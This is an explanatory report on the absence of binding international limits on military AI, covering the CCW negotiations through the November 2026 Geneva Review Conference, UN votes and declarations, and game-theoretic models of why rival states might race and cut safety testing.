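# What happens when no international framework limits AI in military and security use

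## What rules apply to AI in military and security use, and what is missing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that recognises patterns, makes predictions or plans actions. Armed forces, intelligence services and cyber agencies use it for a growing range of work, including steering drones, sorting surveillance footage, choosing targets and searching for flaws in an opponent's computers. The general law of war applies to much of this work, but no binding international agreement sets specific limits on AI in weapons, targeting, nuclear command or cyber operations, or on developing the most capable models for strategic advantage. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over how dangerous this gap is.

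Military and security uses of AI differ enough that a rule for one may not cover another. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its sensors classify as a tank is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that a pilot flies by video link is not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the people who launch an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human, who formally decides.

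Nuclear command consists of the sensors, communication links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and decide whether to order the use of nuclear weapons. AI can be used at any point in this process, from reading radar data to advising on a response. In cyber operations, states break into computer systems to spy on or disrupt them, and AI can find weaknesses in those systems and write the code to exploit them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are not weapons themselves, but states want them for strategic advantage because one model can serve intelligence analysis, hacking, weapons research and the economy.

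Diplomats have given far more attention to autonomous weapons than to other military uses of AI. In 2024 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons, and 73 states replied. A year later he asked about all other military uses of AI, and 31 replied. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, takes the difference as a sign that states have better developed positions on autonomous weapons.

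### The law that already binds states

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm to civilians proportionate to the military advantage they expect, and take precautions. These duties apply whatever the technology, to a software-guided missile as much as to a rifle. They fall on people, and Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR for *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force: "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law."

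Governments discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty in only one forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in Geneva whose parties decide by consensus. By 2019 the governments in its expert group had agreed that humanitarian law applies to such weapons, and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines.

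States disagree about how much human control the law requires. Some have argued for "meaningful human control", which implies constant, analytical decision making by a person. Others hold that the necessary involvement depends on the situation, so a system that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea needs less supervision than one hunting vehicles in a town. In 2025 most of the expert group settled on the chair's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Bruun and colleagues report that states then disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard such control as something humanitarian law already requires, if only implicitly. The United States regards it as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, not as an existing obligation. India and Israel had doubts about the phrase itself, because it might be taken to apply at every stage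 from design to use. If Austria is right, a weapon that nobody meaningfully controls is already illegal, and a treaty would only spell that out. Under the US view, such a weapon is lawful as long as its attacks meet the ordinary tests of humanitarian law.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. This is the closest existing law comes to a safety check on military AI, but it is weak. Each government judges its own weapons, no outside body sees the result, and governments don't have to publish it. The US and Israel have not joined the Protocol, though the US reviews its weapons under its own policy.

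AI also makes legal review harder. A lawyer can ask engineers how widely a shell scatters and rely on the answer for years. A system that learns from data may behave differently after an update, or in terrain unlike that in its training data, so a finding made once may not last. After the November 2026 talks in Geneva, the ICRC made a similar point about the use of autonomous weapons, which it said can be "unpredictable" in a way that a bullet on its trajectory is not. For decision-support software, a government first has to decide whether a program that only proposes targets counts as a "means or method of warfare". If it decides that the program does not, it has nothing to review.

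When a state's forces break these rules, the law of state responsibility requires the state to stop and make reparation, whether a soldier or a program picked the target. This remedy comes after the harm and depends on whether someone can establish what happened. With an AI system, much of the evidence is in logs and software that the accused state holds.

The rules described so far also mostly cover attacks in armed conflict. Reading an early-warning signal, copying files from a foreign ministry and training a large model are not attacks. Other laws, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, apply to parts of this area, but none of them limits how much of the nuclear warning chain a state may hand to software or how capable a model it may build.

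### Declarations and votes on military AI

Since 2023, governments have added texts that deal specifically with military AI. The US led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which lists good practices such as oversight by senior officials, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, in February 2023, included a commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the US dropped it from the version it opened for endorsement that November. The Netherlands and South Korea started the other main effort, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which has ended with a text for governments to endorse. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and a majority is enough, has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons each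 year since 2023 and on military AI more broadly since 2024.

None of these texts is binding, and none provides for inspectors or penalties. They are useful as evidence because of who supports them. The vote counts below come from Bruun and colleagues.

| Text | Support | Notable states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
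| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the US | China |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 in favour | Against: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US. Abstaining: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167 in favour | Against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US. Abstaining: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
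| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | US, China |

Signatures fell steeply, from about 60 to 35, but each summit put forward a different text, and governments may have objected to some wordings more than others. The change in US policy is clearer. The United States endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 but declined to endorse the 2026 one. In the General Assembly, it voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the 2025 one, while Israel went from abstaining to voting no. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift to factors including the change of US administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to particular passages.

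The UN General Assembly asked for little in the resolutions. In the one on autonomous weapons, it called on CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but it scheduled no meetings of its own, although it had done so in the previous year's resolution. In the one on military AI, it did schedule three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, to discuss a report that Guterres had published in June 2025. In the report, he urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, and never machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. He also recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, but neither proposal has been carried out.

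On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted again on autonomous weapons, and 163 states backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote cannot bind the minority, which includes the US and Russia.

### Civilian AI law stops at the defence ministry

Binding laws written specifically for AI exist, and some have an authority to enforce them, but they exclude military use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a 2024 treaty that non-European states may also join, excludes national defence altogether. Its parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that these respect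 international law.

The AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary code of practice spells out how. Developers who follow the code examine whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, aid cyber attacks or manipulate people, and whether humans could lose control of it. A company must therefore consider offensive hacking before it sells such a model in Europe, but the Act does not cover a system that a ministry commissions exclusively for offensive hacking. By January 2026 most large Western developers had signed the code, though Meta had refused and no Chinese company had joined. The European Commission made defence one of 11 priority sectors in its October 2025 strategy for speeding up the use of AI.

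The UN also keeps military AI clearly separate from everything else, as Bruun and colleagues describe. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, on the terms of two new bodies, both limited to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who will report on the technology's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and researchers. Separating military from civilian AI is easy when the technologies differ, but a general-purpose model can have both kinds of customer, so the panel will study systems whose military uses it has no mandate to assess. The US stayed away even from the launch of the civilian Global Dialogue. The day before, it had argued in the Security Council that centralised control of AI would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian governments.

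### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW is the one place where states have come near to writing binding rules. The treaty, adopted in 1980, has few rules of its own and works through five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Campaigners and most governments want a sixth on autonomous weapons. Diplomats took up the subject in the mid-2010s, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017.

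The experts' mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, with every party's agreement (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left the legal form open, so the instrument could be anything from a treaty to a political statement. The group worked on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair revised after each round. Support grew for a two-tier structure, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law and restrict all others. States did not agree on which weapons belong in which tier.

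States also disagreed about which weapons the text should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the US insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description because it is in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to remove it, arguing that lethality depends on how a weapon is used and that the word might exempt systems that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, so that it would exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the UK thought "identify" was redundant and made the description too narrow. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses the narrower wording for now, in which a lethal autonomous weapon system "can identify, select, and engage a target". It also includes a warning that no part of the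 text has consensus until all of it does.

According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the draft, the ICRC welcomed a set of elements that it said reflected real convergence. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, called the September version heavily watered down and blamed the US and Russia.

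### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a Review Conference only every five years, and the seventh, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what came next. Guterres had wanted a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026, but three slower plans had been proposed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year mandate, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end, as Løvold (2026) described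 in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's own count of 98 from the middle of the week, and the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) gives a similar figure, around 100. The CCW has 128 parties, but a majority could not settle the matter because the CCW decides by consensus, which lets any single country block a decision, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

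Russia, the US and Israel stood out among the states opposing a binding instrument. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its dispute over the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The US proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. The Cyprus Mail and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) both report Israel's opposition, but press accounts give little detail of what its delegates did at the talks.

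*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold strongly supports the treaty, and parts of the account rely on what delegates said in corridors because many of the meetings were closed. General-news reports agree with it on the main points. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the mandate's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text in UN drafting. Opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Under another added sentence, the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

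On Friday afternoon, a "framework protocol" was proposed in the closed meeting. Few delegates could explain the term, since the CCW is itself a framework. During the night the majority gave way in steps. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same instrument without the presumption. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions; its head of delegation had said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

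The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the expert group may also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This is a small advance on the previous mandate, under which the experts had to produce only elements of an instrument. They still have no instruction to make it binding, and because they too work by consensus, any state that blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block the word "binding" in 2028. Some newspapers, including ABC Color, reported that states had agreed to open formal negotiations, but Russia had kept that term out of the decision.

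Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from its usual job of reviewing how states carry out the convention, at a time of rising civilian casualties. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Others concluded that the forum itself is the obstacle. The Cyprus Mail cites observers and former military officials who think states should be ready to leave it. States have negotiated outside the UN before, producing the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). In 2025 most governments still preferred the CCW. Like-minded states could write a stricter treaty elsewhere, but Russia, the US and Israel would not have to join it.

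### In what sense there is a vacuum

Commentators often call this situation a vacuum or something similar. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, described a "regulatory void", and NPR's correspondent wrote after the Geneva conference that weapons able to make life-and-death decisions would "remain unregulated" for at least two more years. Some governments disagree. In the expert group in 2025, they argued that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons and that the group should spend its time on technical exchanges and on clarifying how humanitarian law applies.

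International humanitarian law already covers some military uses of AI. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to attack a crowded market breaks the same rules as one who shells it, and the state is responsible for both. The claim that existing law is enough is easiest to defend in cases like this. It is harder to defend where states interpret the law differently, as Austria and the US do on human control, and where each government alone judges its own weapons reviews. Humanitarian law has few rules to clarify for nuclear warning systems, peacetime hacking or the training of frontier models.

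The term "governance vacuum" is more useful if it means the absence of international limits on military and security AI that are binding, specific to AI and checkable, rather than the absence of any law. The Political Declaration, the REAIM texts and the informal understandings that the US and China reached in 2026 are about AI but are not binding. Humanitarian law is binding, but none of its limits are specific to AI. Article 36 requires states that have joined the Protocol to review new weapons, which can include AI weapons, but other states cannot check those reviews. Even a successful outcome in Geneva in 2028 would fill only part of the gap. The CCW has no inspectors, each of its protocols binds only the states that accept it, and the talks cover lethal autonomous weapons but not decision-support software, nuclear command, cyber operations or frontier AI.

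## Why might rivals race when no agreement binds them?

The absence of a rule does not by itself make a government build faster. Most states, for example, have never started a nuclear weapons programme. An explanation of a race has to show how governments react to each other when nobody can hold them to a promise. Political scientists worked out such an explanation during the Cold War, and since 2013 economists and philosophers have built mathematical models that apply it to AI.

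### From fear of a rival to less testing

A company that breaks a contract can lose money in court, but no court has comparable power over a major state. A government that promises to hold back a weapon therefore has to consider what will happen if it keeps its word and its rival does not.

Governments also find it hard to tell how advanced a rival's AI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not what a model in a data centre can do.

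Governments have badly misjudged their rivals' strength even with missiles. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the US built up its own quickly. When the US learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

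A government that prepares for the worst in this way alarms its rival. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. John Herz named the dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis analysed it in a 1978 article that researchers on AI still cite. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, stresses Jervis's point that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Much military AI is hard to tell apart in this way. A model that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to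 the other.

A government that expects its rival to field a new AI system next year has a reason to field its own this year. Testing takes time, especially for systems that learn from data, so the government can gain a few months by cutting trials short. The rival sees the system arrive early, takes this as proof of its fears, and shortens its own trials. This can happen even if neither government wants a war and both know that rushed systems are dangerous.

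### A worked example

Game theorists study such situations with payoffs, numbers that stand for how much each side values an outcome. Suppose states A and B each choose between restraint and racing.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trusting B would not change A's choice, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

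Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2, because a system built in haste may fail. It might attack its own side's troops, or an enemy might hijack it. The other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by showing restraint if B does too (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0), so its best choice depends on what it expects B to do.

If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, which means when *p* is 50% or more. With the original payoff of 4 for racing while B restrains, racing was worth 3*p* + 1, so it was better than restraint at every value of *p*.

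The changed game is a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither state wants to abandon alone. Either both states hold back or both race, depending on what each believes about the other.

The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a declaration of good intentions changes nothing. The payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a penalty that lowers a racer's payoff by more than 1. In a trust dilemma, a state needs only good reason to think that its rival will probably hold back. A non-binding text might supply that reason if governments visibly acted on it, and inspectors would help even if they had no power to punish. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a trust dilemma and relies on trust ends up with 0. One that makes the opposite mistake will race,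 which gives its rival a reason to race too.

A state that expects to win the race, or that wants the weapon for use against a third country, may prefer a race to mutual restraint. Such a state would refuse a treaty, so the lack of one does not explain why it races.

Rivals can sometimes enforce restraint without a court. Suppose the payoffs in the table recur every year, and each state restrains itself until the other races, then races for good. A state that breaks the arrangement gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. It does at least as well by keeping the arrangement if it values next year's payoff at a third or more of this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, the state gets 4 twice and the threshold rises to about 58%. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper by a technology consultant, lists the usual conditions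 for this kind of cooperation: patient players, endless repetition and observable actions. Dasdan thinks AI development fails them. Endless repetition is especially doubtful if one side could win so completely that the loser could never retaliate.

Researchers disagree about whether rivals developing AI face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for a prisoner's dilemma because states care about relative strength. It treats a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down alone becomes less secure, and all of them settle on less safety than they would choose together. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for a trust dilemma, using assumptions that advocates of racing often make. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive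 military advantage, and if states put survival first, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. Both sides would then prefer mutual restraint even to winning the race.

### How much safety a racer gives up

The payoff table shows racing as a single choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a racer would cut its precautions, and many later models build on it.

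In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 in a disaster, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

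Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard must set its own just below *s* − Δ to overtake, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking becomes the better option for the laggard when *s* rises above Δ/*e*, so the leader raises its safety no higher than that. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the gap is zero, the leader takes no precautions.

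Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where no team knows even that. They argue that the second case is more realistic than it sounds, since a laboratory can know its resources without knowing how hard the problem is. For two teams and µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
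|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

More knowledge about capabilities usually makes these races more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions if it is weak, so a dangerous winner appears only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the danger arises when teams are close in capability, which can happen even if both are strong. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra competitors also usually add danger. With enmity at 1 and no information about capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%.

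Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower enmity, merge their projects or agree to leave the equilibrium together. A binding framework would let them do the last. A framework that only published each state's progress might make things worse, at least in a close and hostile race.

### How decisive the race is

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model to allow for luck in research. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and they measure decisiveness with a number, *m*. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead multiplied by *m*. With a lead of 0.2, that chance is 55% when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10.

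In one model of these races, more decisive races, where luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting its precautions, so it keeps them. In the model's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m*, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because a state that sees it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

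Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate how rivals may race harder once they can predict their progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say how much extra effort would help. American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US could forecast the time remaining, and it worked in secret and spent far more. The researchers chose their historical cases to show how their model works, so the cases don't test it. The example still suggests that beliefs matter as well as facts, since a government that overestimates how certain and rapid progress will be may take risks that the actual race doesn't justify.

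Precautions fall further in race models where the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance through its own failed tests. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, since its rival's carelessness can still ruin both, and the likely loser tends to be the more careless. These models fit frontier AI better than ones in which only the winner's system is dangerous, because the state that comes second will still have a powerful system.

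### Newer models

Modelers in 2025 and 2026 paid more attention to whether rivals would want to stop. In a model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one with less effort spent on reducing risk. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

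*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when two states would race towards superintelligence and when they would pause until it is safe. If they race, there is a 15% risk that the winner loses control of it. The model allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat by a rival. It measures the severity of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, so a severity of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. For two equally capable states, the formulas produce these ranges.

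| Assumptions | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | Cost below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Winner takes 70%, outcome fairly predictable | Cost below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

The middle column, the trust dilemma, covers a wide range. Roussel and colleagues also describe a case with unequal states, in which the leading state is frightened enough to pause but the lagging state sees a chance to overtake it and races. They conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest, and they cite opinion polls and government statements as signs that leaders increasingly fear a catastrophe. This evidence is weaker than their mathematics, because a government can sign a declaration about risk without changing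 its programme. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that each side chooses only once. Two firms set their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while knowledge about safety advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Three outcomes are possible:

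- When the risk is low, only racing can last. Both firms earn more by racing together than by slowing down together.
- When the risk is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Both firms would earn more under restraint, but neither gains by slowing down if the other is certain to race.
- When the risk is high, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

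A treaty would matter most at intermediate risk. At low risk, the firms would not want one, but the public might, because a disaster would also harm people outside the firms and the model includes only lost profits.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide progress until they release a product. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds, and at intermediate risk restraint can collapse if the delay is too long. Hidden progress can therefore turn a problem of trust into one that needs enforcement. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge raises risk, but in their model rivals choose only once, so news that the other side is close only tempts them to cut corners. When rivals can keep adjusting, each can see a breach and respond, and expecting that response discourages cheating. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, and they say only that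 their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries directly and likewise finds that mutual restraint benefits both while mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

Rivals may still race when the danger is greater. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly the whole prize. In that model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational rivals deploy a system despite an expected loss. Everyone shares the catastrophe, whoever causes it, so a state that expects its rival to go ahead gains no protection by waiting. Roussel and colleagues find room for a pause because, in their model, holding back makes a state safer if its rival also holds back. Which result applies depends on whether a state believes its rival might stop.

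How bad a state considers defeat also affects whether it races. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models conquest by a rival as being as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by AI, but notes that states would probably prefer conquest. Treating conquest as less bad in the model can make a state more tempted to break an agreement, since it would lose less if it were defeated in the race that follows. Yet in *Racing to the Precipice*, a milder defeat makes racers more careful. Lower enmity, which makes defeat less bad, can therefore make a race easier to start but safer once it has begun.

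### How well the assumptions fit

These models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that many people shape real policy, and that an American president thinks about an election every four years. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, although they describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. Companies that develop frontier AI also compete for customers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove one reason for them to hurry, but unless it also limited commercial development, companies in the same country would still compete with each other. Organisations can also continue a project out of habit. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

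The assumption of a single winner is plausible for only some military AI. Nobody can permanently win the contest to build better drones, because each side can copy or counter the other's latest design. The assumption is more plausible for superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues report serious doubts there too. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. If they are right, the race is less decisive than many models assume, and states have less reason to cut corners. Governments may still act on the fear of a decisive winner, even if it is mistaken.

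Safety and speed do not always conflict. An army has its own reasons to test whether a drone will strike friendly vehicles or lose its way, because such a drone is useless to it. In an extreme example, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the argument that states have seldom used biological weapons, despite the weakness of the treaty banning them, because the weapons are likely to infect the user. Safety and speed are more likely to conflict when the harm falls largely on other people or comes later. A program that misidentifies civilians may still win battles, and a model that its developers cannot fully control may perform well for months. Governments have the least incentive to test for these dangers, so this is where an outside rule would change their behaviour most.

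No model establishes the actual payoffs. Nobody has measured how much a government fears defeat or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and leaders of the same government may disagree about both. Abraham and colleagues assume that all countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, but in practice one state may think it is in a trust dilemma while its rival believes that the winner takes everything.

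### What would show the mechanism at work

If fear of a rival drives a state's programme, the programme should speed up when the rival appears to gain and slow down when the rival turns out to be behind. In the missile race of the 1950s, the US did speed up when it believed it was losing. But it kept building after discovering in 1961 that it was far ahead, and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Fear of having fallen behind cannot explain this later growth.

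Evidence that rivalry weakens testing would have to show that officials dropped or shortened checks because a rival might field its system first. A shortened trial could also result from a tight budget or an urgent need at the front, and a government at war would probably hurry even if no other state were developing AI. Internal records would be more convincing than speeches, since officials who want money have a reason to mention a rival.

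A government's response to a serious offer of mutual limits would help show why it is racing. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, a state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it should accept a limit if it is confident that its rival is bound too. A state that refuses may doubt the inspections. If it trusts them and still refuses, it wants the capability for some other reason, and a treaty open to all would not have stopped it.

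## Are states in a military AI arms race?

In an arms race, each side builds up its forces because the other does. But armies also replace worn-out equipment, copy what worked in other countries' wars and buy newly available technology. A government could spend more on AI for any of these reasons without a rival in mind. The signs of a race would be spending that responds to a rival's, new organisations meant to match or outpace that rival, and official documents that cite the rival as the reason for the build-up.

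Talk of an "AI race" conflates three contests. Armed forces compete to field military AI, such as drones and targeting software. Companies compete to build frontier AI, with some help from their governments. Governments compete to control the advanced chips that both kinds of AI need. A country can compete in one without competing in the others.

### The American build-up

American officials openly call their military AI programme a race. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote in the memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He launched seven "pace-setting projects", including one on new ways of fighting with AI and one on AI agents that help to plan campaigns and strikes, and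 gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. He also wanted the forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

The memorandum is weaker evidence about what drives the race. Hegseth wrote of building on a lead over "our adversaries", but the public text doesn't name China or any other country, and he attributed the race to the pace of innovation in American companies. The memorandum's classified annexes may be more specific.

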